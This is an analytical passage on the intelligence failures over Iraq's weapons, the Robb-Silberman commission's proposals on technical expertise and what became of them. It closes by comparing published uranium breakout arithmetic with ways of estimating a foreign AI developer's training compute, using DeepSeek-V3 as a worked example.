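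The commission blamed the error on a failure to do "proper technical analysis informed by thorough knowledge of the relevant weapons technology". This is the strongest support in the Iraq chapter for the commission's general diagnosis. But the commissioners also named a deeper cause, the analysts' readiness to accept any evidence that seemed to confirm their assumptions. The Army centre lacked expertise, but the CIA's failure was mostly one of judgment, because the Energy Department had given it the right answer more than a year before the estimate.

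### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The agencies were highly confident that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it had mobile plants for making them. Nearly all their information about these plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. It passed the results to the DIA's human intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to verify who he was or what he could have seen. Officials there told the commission that they were only a conduit and that analysts had to judge his credibility.

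WINPAC's biological weapons analysts assessed Curveball as technical specialists might be expected to, and found his descriptions detailed, accurate and consistent with earlier reports. American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked. These findings showed that such a plant was possible, but not that Iraq had one. A chemical engineer can describe a workable plant that does not exist, and the better his engineering, the more he will impress other engineers.

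Most of the warning signs about Curveball were not technical. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was describing him as out of control and could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his information was true. At one site, satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

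The dispute peaked at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. A manager from the division that dealt with the foreign service argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. She pointed out that his information had improved suspiciously over time and had dried up once he had the right to stay in the country that took him in. WINPAC's analyst defended him on technical grounds and questioned whether the manager knew his reports well enough to judge. The official who had called the meeting thought the analyst had mastered the case, and the analyst seems to have won. According to the manager, the head of the CIA's clandestine service later told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and should leave that to the analysts, though he did not remember the conversation.

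Here the CIA gave too much weight to technical expertise, whereas in the dispute over the tubes the agencies gave too little to the people with the most relevant technical knowledge. The useful expertise in this case was in judging people, but the officers who had it could not prevail over a specialist who found the engineering convincing.

Policymakers could not see how thin the evidence was. The agencies attributed the claim about mobile plants to several sources, but apart from Curveball, these were three people who had each supplied one report. The DIA had labelled one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on this man and Curveball in his speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell of the doubts. George Tenet, who ran the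 CIA, and his deputy denied hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator. The commissioners were confident that the deputy had heard some version of the doubts, but could not establish how much he had heard.

Investigators in Iraq later learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. He said he had been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was out of the country at the time. In 2003, US-led forces found two trailers that the CIA first took for the mobile plants he had described, but they had almost certainly been made to produce hydrogen. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

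More biologists would probably not have prevented this failure. It began as a collection problem, because the agencies had no direct access to their main source and almost no other evidence. It became a problem of judgment when doubts about the source reached the CIA and its managers set them aside.

### A type of truck

The agencies based their claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again mostly on satellite images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving goods in and out of ammunition depots at about 11 sites. Some of the trucks were "Samarra-type" tankers, which Iraq had regularly used when moving chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War.

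According to the commission, analysts took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons. Because there were many tankers at many depots, they inferred that Iraq had already issued chemical weapons to its forces, and so must have restarted production within the past year. Each conclusion depended on the one before it, and the first was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply. A tanker could also have been there to deliver water or put out fires.

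Even the increase in traffic may not have been real. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, when analysts began to notice the trucks. Some of the depots had not been regularly observed before, so nobody knew how much traffic was normal there. The people who directed the satellites knew that coverage had changed, but not all of the analysts did. The analysts needed to know about this change much more than they needed to know about chemistry, and since others in the system did know about it, the error belongs with the judgment gaps.

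Even when analysts knew the necessary chemistry, they sometimes used it to explain away flaws in weak evidence. One source reported that Iraq had built a castor-oil factory that could be used to make the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans can yield ricin, a different poison, but not sarin, so they decided that he must have meant a factory able to make both. Another source claimed that Iraq had a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. The analysts recognized this claim as absurd, but still rated him moderately credible and used other parts of his account.

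The mistakes also reinforced one another. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological ones. Some chemical analysts had doubts about the stockpile, but reports of a hidden mobile biological programme persuaded them that Iraq was probably hiding chemical weapons too. Curveball's reports therefore made the interpretation of the trucks seem more certain than it was, even though they had nothing to do with the trucks.

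### Missiles, Libya and al-Qa'ida

The agencies did better on Iraq's missiles. They were right that some exceeded the United Nations range limit, but overestimated by how much because the engine was less effective than they thought. They also wrongly claimed that Iraq had kept a few dozen older Scud-type missiles, which they inferred largely from gaps in Iraq's records. The engineering error therefore affected only the range estimate, not the mistaken belief that Iraq still had Scuds.

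The commission counted Libya as a success, even though the agencies involved were the same ones that failed on Iraq and had the same shortage of technical analysts. In their letter to President Bush, the commissioners credited the agencies' successes in general to inventive collection methods that involved several agencies. The shortage was therefore not enough by itself to cause failure, at least when the agencies had good information. It may still have made failure more likely where information was poor.

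The agencies underestimated al-Qa'ida's work on biological weapons in Afghanistan, the opposite of their error on Iraq in 2002. The commissioners pointed to inadequate collection, which had given the agencies little insight into the group's capabilities or intentions. A small group working in secret leaves less to observe than a state with factories and import orders. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991. The al-Qa'ida case shows why routinely discounting uncertain evidence would not be a safe response to the mistakes of 2002.

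### Assumptions about Saddam Hussein

The political scientist Robert Jervis, among others, thought that plausible assumptions about Saddam Hussein did more damage than technical ignorance. Much of the commission's account supports this. Saddam had used chemical weapons, concealed his programmes and obstructed inspectors until they could no longer work, and the obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide.

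The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ordered the destruction of his weapons in 1991, chiefly because he wanted an end to economic sanctions, and had then let others believe he still had some because he feared Iran. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew. In December 2002 he told his military leaders that Iraq had no such weapons, which surprised them. It is hard to blame American analysts for failing to discover this when many senior Iraqi commanders apparently went on believing, even after Saddam told them otherwise, that he was keeping some weapons in reserve.

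The commissioners blamed the intelligence agencies for never considering that Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. In 12 years the agencies did not produce a single paper on the possibility. A senior intelligence officer for the region said the idea was so far from analysts' thinking that it would have been very difficult to publish even as a devil's advocate exercise. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons left, but the prevailing view was so strong that intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

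Ellen Laipson, who was vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, largely agrees. She writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that analysts had been on a kind of automatic pilot about Saddam's regime since long before Bush took office. She also thinks the commission gave too little attention to the United Nations inspectors. In her account, the inspectors came to know Iraq better than any government did, and in the mid to late 1990s they began to doubt that it had weapons stocks left. US analysts had little new information to challenge them with, but were reluctant to believe that a UN body could be as tough-minded as they were. Analysts also see it as their job to warn, so suggesting that things may be better than they look goes against their training.

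The agencies' assumptions about Saddam do not fully explain the errors, because the agencies held the same assumptions throughout the 1990s and for years drew more cautious conclusions. In 2000 they said they saw no major steps to rebuild the nuclear programme, and through 2001 they still reported no evidence of large-scale chemical production. Their earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. In each field, new evidence then helped turn suspicion into a firm claim: Curveball's reporting from 2000 (biological), the tubes from 2001 (nuclear) and the trucks from 2002 (chemical). If better technical review had discredited that evidence, the agencies would have had little to support those claims except Iraq's history.

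Other things had also changed. Analysts wrote the 2002 estimate in a hurry, a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with a war in prospect. They may have been more willing to believe the worst. Still, the new evidence clearly mattered, since the agencies cited it as the reason for their firmer claims.

Laipson notes in her article for the Arms Control Association that the agencies could bring in leading scientists from universities and private laboratories to criticize their work, and often did so on less important questions. She finds it particularly disturbing that they seemed to neglect these checks on Iraq. But she also warns that outside experts can be chosen for political reasons and may simply replace one mistaken judgment with another.

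### What better technical review would have changed

The commission did not sort its cases by the three gaps, but its account suggests the following:

| Case | Result | Main gap | Would more technical knowledge have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | Underestimated | Collection | Probably little |
| Aluminium tubes | Misread as centrifuge parts | Judgment, and expertise at the Army centre | Yes, if the CIA had accepted it |
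| Mobile laboratories | Invented by a source | Collection, then judgment | Probably not |
| Chemical weapons | Overestimated | Judgment | Somewhat, if it included how satellite coverage had changed |
| Al-Qa'ida's biological work | Underestimated | Collection | Unclear |

A better review would have made the biggest difference to the judgment about the tubes. If the Army centre had looked up the Nasser 81, it would have found an exact match for them, and the CIA would have lost the support of the government's own rocket experts. The agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme, and the commission judged that the rest of the nuclear evidence did not make a persuasive case. An estimate without the tubes should therefore have been much weaker. It might not have reached the opposite conclusion, since the Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and still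 believed the programme had been revived.

Deeper review would have exposed the weak evidence for only one of the other two claims about Iraq, the one based on the trucks, and only if the reviewers had included someone who knew how the satellites' schedule had changed. Curveball's reports had already passed a technical review, so exposing their weakness required an investigation of the man himself.

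The assumptions about Saddam explain more of the Iraq failure than missing expertise does. They help explain why the CIA refused to check the Medusa, the temporary wall and the castor-oil factory, three cases in which the agencies had the relevant knowledge or could easily have obtained it. Missing expertise explains part of one major error. The commissioners thought the agencies could have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew, and technical review could certainly have helped with that. But the commissioners did not claim that better work would have led the agencies to the truth.

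However, Iraq is a poor test of the commission's main worry about science and technology. The disputed equipment was old: an artillery rocket copied from an Italian one, centrifuge designs that even WINPAC considered dated, and tanker trucks from the 1980s. The United States had people who understood all of it, and the main difficulty was getting others to consult or believe them. The commission's warning was about new, fast-changing commercial technologies, where the agencies might have nobody who knew enough to object.

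## What the commission recommended and what became of it

To prepare the agencies for unfamiliar technologies, the commissioners proposed hiring more technical analysts, consulting more outside scientists and giving analysts time for long-term research. They also wanted new offices that would make the agencies share their work and challenge one another. In the *Analysis* chapter, only Recommendation 12 was specifically about science and technology. The others applied to analysts in general, but several would probably have mattered most in technical subjects, where one specialist often worked alone.

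The commissioners knew that earlier reviews had changed little. They cited nine studies, the oldest from 1949, that had found many of the same faults. They blamed the lack of progress on the agencies' resistance to change, the secrecy of the work and a lack of political will, and hoped that the new DNI would do better.

But his powers were limited. Most of the agencies still belonged to other departments, so the commission expected him to manage them more by controlling money and staff than by giving orders. He could move employees between agencies for up to two years, but he had to agree on the procedures with the agencies affected, and their heads could use the negotiations to obstruct him.

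### More technical knowledge

In Recommendation 12, the commission asked the DNI to name one person to lead the improvement of science, technology and weapons analysis across the agencies. This person would periodically report to the DNI on how capable the agencies were and suggest improvements. The commissioners did not propose giving this person a budget or the power to hire. The main benefit would have been to require one official to know which technologies the agencies were neglecting.

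The commission also called for more analysts with scientific experience, outside experts to review the agencies' work, and money set aside for in-depth research on emerging technologies. To guard against technological surprise, it wanted analysts to use crisis simulations and "red teaming", in which they play an adversary deciding how to use a new technology.

Hiring would help close the expertise gap, and outside review could also help with the judgment gap. An independent rocket engineer might have told the Army's ground intelligence centre that many countries made rockets from the alloy it thought unsuitable for them. But review works only if the agency accepts criticism. The Energy Department in effect reviewed the CIA's theory about the aluminium tubes, and the CIA rejected its conclusion.

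The commissioners also proposed at least one "sponsored research institute", a non-profit that the agencies would fund but largely leave to run itself. It would study long-term questions, challenge accepted views and find experts in universities and business, and it could pay more than the agencies usually offered. It would work for all the agencies, so nobody could suspect one of them of hiring experts to support its own position. The dispute over the tubes shows why this mattered, because the CIA's own contractors ran the later strength tests and corrected their results after the CIA objected. An institute funded by the agencies might also have hesitated to contradict them, so the commissioners suggested creating several competing institutes.

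A third proposal was a long-term research unit under the National Intelligence Council, where analysts would not have to write for the President's Daily Brief. This addressed the complaint that daily writing left no time to build expertise. At least half the unit's staff would come on loan from other agencies, usually for two years. They would bring a sense of what policymakers needed and return to their old offices with deeper knowledge. A trained biologist could study a foreign programme properly in two years, but a generalist probably could not learn biology in that time.

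The commissioners also wanted about 50 analysts who specialized in open sources. They wrote that analysts who receive secret reports too often treat public information as less important. The specialists would join offices that were willing to experiment. They would write their own papers and show colleagues how to find public material and judge its reliability. The commissioners expected the need for these specialists to fade as younger analysts arrived. They also proposed an office to develop software for sorting and translating foreign-language documents, because the agencies could never hire enough linguists.

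These measures would suit fields such as genetics, where the Intelligence Science Board had argued in 2004 that the valuable information was already public. But the open-source specialists would still have needed scientists to help them understand the foreign papers they found.

### More challenge and better coordination

The commissioners wanted every analyst to make a habit of competitive analysis, starting in the first training course. They praised a CIA group that wrote deliberately speculative "red cell" papers. They said these papers had been especially valuable on Libya, but gave the details only in the classified report.

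The commission's advice on organising independent analysis was not quite consistent. It recommended "offices dedicated to independent analysis", but in the text below that recommendation it warned that an office with no job except dissent would lose credibility and develop biases of its own. It preferred to have different people play devil's advocate case by case. That approach might have helped with Iraq, where the agencies never considered in writing the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. It would help less in a new technical field where only one analyst knew the subject.

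To improve coordination, the commissioners proposed "Mission Managers" on the DNI's staff. Each would be responsible for one priority subject, such as China, and for knowing what the agencies did and did not understand about it. The managers would use a shared directory of analysts' skills to find missing expertise and direct collection towards the questions analysts could not answer.

The commission proposed a National Counter Proliferation Center to manage intelligence on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The center would have a staff of about 100 at most and access to all the relevant secret programmes. It would plan collection and make sure people with the right technical knowledge were studying foreign weapons. It would also coordinate other agencies' analysts, and do its own analysis only where nobody else covered a subject well enough.

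The commission kept the proposed center small because it distrusted large ones. It thought the Iraq case had shown that centers can crowd out competing views, and it warned that they start turf disputes and can outlast the problems they were created to solve. The center was therefore mainly meant to fix gaps in collection and judgment. It could find experts who already worked for the government but could not supply new ones.

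*Analysis* also recommended that a separate body routinely compare the agencies' finished assessments with what later proved true, because agencies should not evaluate their own work. This would have made it possible to check whether the other proposals worked. The CIA already had a staff for evaluating its products, but it had too little money and prestige to have much effect.

### Experts on biological weapons

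The commissioners thought the agencies were less prepared for biological weapons than for any other weapon of mass destruction. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people and led to more than $1 billion in decontamination costs, although the anthrax could have cost less than $2,500 to make. A senior official in the CIA's Counterproliferation Division told the commission that the agencies knew no more about the biological threat than they had five years earlier, and that in another five years they would know even less.

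Part of the difficulty was that few people had the relevant experience. An analyst studying a foreign nuclear programme could consult any of the thousands of Americans working on nuclear programmes. But the United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme 35 years earlier, so there were no working biological weapon-makers to consult.

The commissioners took their model from the JASONs, a group of leading scientists that the Defense Department had founded when it faced a similar shortage of nuclear physicists in the late 1950s. The JASONs receive secret briefings, write classified studies and are paid for their work, and scientists compete to join. The commissioners proposed a National Biodefense Initiative with four parts:

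- a paid advisory group of leading life scientists
- part-time government service for biologists and health professionals, who would review analysis and answer analysts' questions
- fellowships of one to two years for scientists doing relevant unclassified research after their doctorates
- scholarships for graduate students who agreed to work in intelligence afterwards

The commission also wanted a working group to connect the intelligence agencies with government biologists, and a deputy at the new center responsible only for biological weapons.

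The DIA already ran a small programme called Bio-Chem 2020, in which outside scientists discussed emerging dangers and wrote papers on general threats. They did not review the agencies' assessments of particular weapons programmes. The commissioners thought advice from unpaid outsiders was too irregular, but some of the agencies' own scientists had not published research for more than a decade.

The intelligence agencies were not entirely to blame for their distance from scientists. A senior official at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, complained about the quality of intelligence on biological weapons. But when someone suggested that the institutes could analyse public sources themselves, the official was immediately reluctant.

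The commissioners thought the failures of collection were much worse than those of analysis, so more biologists would have addressed only the smaller part of the problem. Biologists could still have helped with one part of collection. The commissioners wrote that the government could have learned a considerable amount about al-Qa'ida's biological programme from public and government sources. Someone with scientific training would be more likely to recognize which purchases, publications or people mattered.

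### The White House's answer

Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, oversaw a three-month review of the recommendations. On 29 June 2005 a fact sheet, the White House's *Bush Administration Implements WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005), announced that the administration had endorsed 70 of the 74. The wording was more careful in the detailed response, the White House's *Bush Administration Actions To Implement WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005), where the administration endorsed "the objectives" of those 70. On technical analysis it often accepted the commission's aim without adopting its method:

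| Proposal | Main gap | White House response |
|---|---|---|
| A leader for technical analysis, more hiring and outside review | Expertise | Two of the DNI's officials would take unspecified measures |
| Independent research institute | Expertise and judgment | No new institute; existing contracts would do |
| Long-term research unit | Expertise | A sound aim; the DNI would look at alternatives |
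| Competitive analysis | Judgment | More training and guidance |
| About 50 open-source specialists | Expertise | A new official to promote open sources; no commitment to the 50 |
| National Counter Proliferation Center | Collection and judgment | Accepted |
| Biological experts | Expertise | A plan for regular scientific advice; no commitment to fellowships or scholarships |

The administration answered Recommendation 12 in one sentence, which gave no hiring figure, deadline or funding. It also split responsibility between two of the DNI's officials, the science and technology chief and the deputy for analysis, whereas the commissioners had wanted one leader. The administration rejected a new institute, saying that the agencies already worked with outside organisations, but it did not explain how those arrangements would solve the problems of low pay and of experts being seen as belonging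 to a single agency.

The White House favoured a directory of analysts and technical experts in principle, but said the design would have to account for security. It promised a programme to evaluate the quality of finished analysis. It marked three recommendations for further study, including one on holding organisations to account for the flawed assessments of Iraq.

These were statements of intent, made three months after the commission reported. They show that the administration was more willing to create a center and appoint officials than to commit to new ways of obtaining expertise.

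### What became of the new bodies

The DNI opened the National Counter Proliferation Center in late 2005. It later took on biosecurity and became the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. In August 2025 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut her office's staff by more than 40 per cent and fold the center's work into other offices. The center had lasted almost 20 years, far longer than many government reforms. This is evidence that successive DNIs were willing to keep it, but not that estimates of foreign weapons had become more accurate.

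The Open Source Center also opened in late 2005, based at the CIA as the commissioners had wanted. In 2015 the CIA made it part of a new directorate for digital work and renamed it the Open Source Enterprise.

The government carried out two other proposals more fully than the White House had promised. The National Intelligence Council gained a long-range analysis unit, and the DNI's office set up a Biological Sciences Experts Group. Both followed the commission's ideas fairly closely, so the government did act on at least some of its advice on expertise.

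The 2004 reform law, not the commission, created the DNI's science and technology office and a committee of the agencies' senior scientists. In a speech published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006), the DNI said these scientists had reviewed the agencies' performance and found gaps in missions, capabilities and underlying processes. The White House had given the science and technology office's chief a share of the responsibility for analysing foreign technology, but the office dealt mainly with the agencies' own technology, so this analysis could easily come second.

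The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) has a similar limitation, because developing intelligence tools does not by itself give analysts a better understanding of a foreign laboratory. The commissioners had asked for the DNI to have a large research fund of his own, since individual agencies might neglect promising early-stage work. In 2006 the DNI announced a programme modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and this became IARPA. It gave the DNI a way to pay for research and deal directly with scientists.

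### The 2006 review

In June 2006 Eric Haseltine, the DNI's science and technology chief, asked for a study of how the spread of science and technology threatened US superiority in areas important to intelligence. He wanted recommendations within four months. The Intelligence Science Board completed the study, *The Intelligence Community and Science and Technology* (2006), that November.

The Board reported that other countries were closing the gap with the United States faster than the United States was working to maintain it. Industry was paying for more of the research, so the US government had less control over it and knew less than ever about what researchers were doing. The Board concluded that neither the intelligence agencies nor American scientific institutions had proposed a workable strategy for dealing with this.

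Its most useful observations concerned analysts' working conditions. Analysts often relied on intermediaries who collected information and passed on their own conclusions, so the analysts had a poor grasp of the basics of their subjects. They could not directly join the international networks where foreign experts exchanged ideas. New recruits had to wait for security clearances and then worked on computers largely cut off from the outside world.

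The Intelligence Science Board wanted the agencies to put recruits to work while their clearances were pending, and to let analysts talk to foreign experts openly or anonymously. It also wanted them to learn more from Americans who worked for multinational companies. A new office in Washington would not bring about these changes to rules and habits unless someone accepted the security risks. The Board wrote that many people in the agencies recognized the problem but could do nothing about it.

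The Board strongly supported IARPA but warned that merging existing, underfunded programmes under a new name would probably fail. It asked for at least twice the combined budget of the organisations that would form the new agency. Half the staff would come from private science and half from intelligence, for terms of two to four years. The Board also wanted IARPA to accept that most of its projects would fail. It pointed to CORONA, the first US spy satellite programme, which had failed in launch after launch before it succeeded.

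The evidence behind the review was thin. The Federation of American Scientists called it largely derivative of earlier studies, with little original analysis. The review's appendices covered research spending, scientific education, nanotechnology, biotechnology and access to the internet. They described well how the world had changed, but did not compare analysts' past judgments with the facts. The review is therefore better evidence of the obstacles insiders had noticed than of the quality of the agencies' technical assessments.

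The public could not read it until December 2010, two years after the Federation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. That same year, the government abolished the Intelligence Science Board, which had been an independent source of criticism on this subject.

### The 2013 review

In 2002 Congress provided for a second, much broader inquiry by the National Commission for the Review of the Research and Development Programs of US intelligence, and in 2010 it amended the inquiry's mandate. The commission finished its work on 29 May 2013, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Related Commissions, Other Select or Special Committees and Special Reports*. Its members included senators and representatives from both parties.

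They met research leaders and security experts from the agencies, the Defense Department, the White House, universities and industry. They also requested data on research budgets and priorities from across the Intelligence Community and studied five research topics in more detail.

Their first finding was that the agencies made only a "limited effort" to learn about rivals' intentions and capabilities in research, especially non-military research. By then the DNI had 15 National Intelligence Managers, who each coordinated collection and analysis in one area. One was responsible for assessing developments in science and technology worldwide, but that manager's office paid too little attention to private industry, where many of the advances were taking place. The members also struggled to see any significant change in the agencies' plans in response to the global spread of research.

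This is the closest thing in the public record to a test of Recommendation 12. The manager's job resembled the one the Robb-Silberman commissioners had proposed, although it covered collection as well as analysis. Eight years after their report, the office was still weak on commercial technology, one of the five areas that had worried them most. So naming a leader was not enough, but a clearer instruction to study foreign companies might have fixed at least part of the problem.

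The members recommended comprehensive intelligence on foreign science, drawing on public sources and on what US counterintelligence knew about the theft of technology. They wanted the agencies to use this intelligence when deciding which research to fund themselves. The agencies' own research was the members' main subject, so they had less reason than the Intelligence Science Board to argue for more technical analysts. However, they judged the agencies' effort and coverage, and did not report how often the agencies had misjudged a foreign technology.

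The report opened with a 1948 warning from a task force under Ferdinand Eberstadt that failing to assess enemy science might be more immediately catastrophic than any other intelligence failure. The concern was almost as old as the CIA, which Congress had created the year before.

### Why the complaint persisted

One explanation is that the government never carried out the advice properly. In *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004*, a Congressional Research Service report, Best (2004) found that commissions had repeatedly proposed reorganising the agencies. The limited authority of the directors of Central Intelligence and the influence of the State and Defense Departments had discouraged major plans from within. Best also describes the results of the legal changes of the mid-1990s as "not far-reaching".

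The record after 2005 partly fits this explanation. The White House turned down the research institute and made no firm commitment to more technical analysts. The National Commission also found in 2013 that the agencies' strategic planning for research was inadequate and that they knew too little about what they were spending research money on. It recommended giving their research leaders more power. The Robb-Silberman commissioners had expected the DNI to lead mainly through his control of money, but he apparently still did not have firm enough control over research spending.

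Another explanation is that reorganisation cannot solve the problem, because its causes lie mostly outside the agencies. According to *The R&D Future of Intelligence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, most research now takes place abroad, and companies and other non-government bodies fund most of the research done in the United States. A new office cannot reverse that, make government pay competitive for young engineers, or remove the need for security clearances.

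The evidence partly supports both explanations, but for different remedies. The government created a center, a science office, an open-source organisation, a research agency and a manager for science and technology. Reviewers in 2013 still found the same blind spot towards private industry, which is good evidence that changing the structure was not enough. There is much less evidence on whether a well-paid independent institute or easier contact with foreign scientists would have worked. The White House declined the institute, and the Intelligence Science Board was still asking for easier contact in 2006.

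It is also possible that the agencies improved and still fell behind. The 2013 reviewers thought research was growing around the world faster than the agencies' ability to understand it. If so, the agencies could have had better technical analysts than in 2005 and still have covered a smaller share of the research that mattered. The repeated criticism is consistent with either this or no improvement at all. To tell which happened, someone would have to compare many technical judgments from before and after the reforms with what later proved true. Neither the 2006 nor the 2013 reviewers reported such a comparison.

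## Estimating a weapons programme and estimating an AI programme

Analysts who estimate how fast a country could enrich uranium for a bomb often publish their arithmetic, so outsiders can check it. They start with the number of centrifuges and the capacity of each. An estimate of a foreign AI programme can start the same way, with chips instead of centrifuges. But two laboratories with the same chips can build models of very different quality, so analysts also have to test the models.

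### The arithmetic of enrichment

Many of the published estimates are of Iran's "breakout time". *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes this as the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent U-235, the lighter isotope needed for a bomb, while weapon-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent.

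Specialists measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). According to the Princeton physicist Rob Goldston, the total is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and by the separative power of each one. Doubling the number of centrifuges therefore halves the time needed.

The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* works through an example using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Suppose a country's centrifuges together do 6,000 SWU a year, and it starts with partly enriched uranium, so that each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes only 17.7 SWU. The country could then produce about 338 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, containing 305 kilograms of U-235. One bomb is usually assumed to need 25 kilograms of U-235, so this would be enough for 12 bombs a year, or one a month. The Washington Institute adds that this assumes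 the centrifuges perform perfectly.

The time a country needs to enrich uranium to 90 per cent depends as much on its starting material as on its centrifuges. Goldston calculates that Iran had used about 55,330 SWU to produce its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but needed only 564 more to bring all of it to 90 per cent. The plant in the example above could do that remaining work in about five weeks.

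Analysts also disagree about which machines to count. In 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry argued that a deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) reports that Iran had installed 18,458 first-generation centrifuges and 1,008 of a newer type, but was running only about 10,180. The framework for the deal allowed 5,060 for enrichment. The political scientist Alan Kuperman objected that Iran would also use the roughly 14,000 machines it could keep for spare parts. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepted the same physics and agreed that Iran would use the spares, but answered that installing and balancing them would take considerable time.

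The result is a lower limit on the time needed to enrich the uranium, and excludes the rest of the weapon. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that Iran would need up to two weeks to enrich fuel for five to eight weapons, which it described as a theoretical minimum for Iran's known machines running continuously. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that such estimates often assume the worst case and can vary a lot, but that the output of Iran's first-generation centrifuge, one of the main numbers in the calculation, is fairly well established.

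The calculation cannot include undiscovered plants. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, US intelligence judged that if Iran decided to build a weapon, it would more likely use secret facilities than the ones inspectors were watching. The published estimates were therefore most precise about the route that US intelligence considered less likely.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

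A developer trains an AI model by running a huge number of calculations on specialised chips. The calculations gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The total number of calculations is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer also needs data centres, electricity, training data, staff and good algorithms. The visible results are models, scientific papers and test scores.

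The same kinds of evidence show different things about the two programmes:

| Evidence | Enrichment programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Buildings and construction, but not machines indoors or underground | Data centres, cooling and power lines, but not the chips inside or what they are computing |
| Trade records | Orders for parts, many of which have other uses | Chip purchases, but not smuggled, home-made or rented chips |
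| Public documents | Inspectors' counts of machines and uranium | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |
| Direct examination | Inspectors visit declared plants | Outsiders test released models |

Electricity supply is probably the most useful physical sign, because it limits how many chips a site can run. But a data centre may spend most of its time answering customers' questions instead of training new models, and the two uses look the same from above.

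Trade records are an incomplete guide to the computing power a company uses, since it can train on chips it does not own. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have long rented capacity to Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, is trying to move from foreign chips to Huawei's. A count of chips shipped to China would include neither the rented capacity nor the Huawei chips.

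Staff, data and algorithms leave even fewer physical traces. Papers name some researchers and describe some methods. A developer may also get part of its training data from a rival, by training its model on the answers of the rival's stronger one, a practice known as distillation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

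Developers differ widely in what they publish. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, has a table of what developers disclosed about their training. For its V3 model, DeepSeek gave the number of chips, the hours they ran, the amount of training text and a cost. The entry for ERNIE 4.5, another Chinese model, has a chip count but no hours or amount of text. For MiniMax-M1, also Chinese, the hours cover only the last stage of training.

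When a developer discloses little, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated the training compute of the Chinese model GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer had said that the model was trained on ten trillion tokens (pieces of words), but not how many parameters it had, so Epoch AI used an unsourced guess of 200 billion. If the true number was half that, the training compute was also half the estimate.

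American AI developers keep secrets too. In a later table, Epoch AI marks its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative and its figure for DeepSeek-V3 as confident, so outsiders can describe the Chinese model's training better than that of a leading American one.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days using all the chips.

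To convert chip-hours into training compute, an analyst multiplies the time in seconds by the chip's top speed and by its utilisation, the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H800's rated top speed is about 989 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. At full speed, 2.788 million hours would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More realistic assumptions give:

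| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

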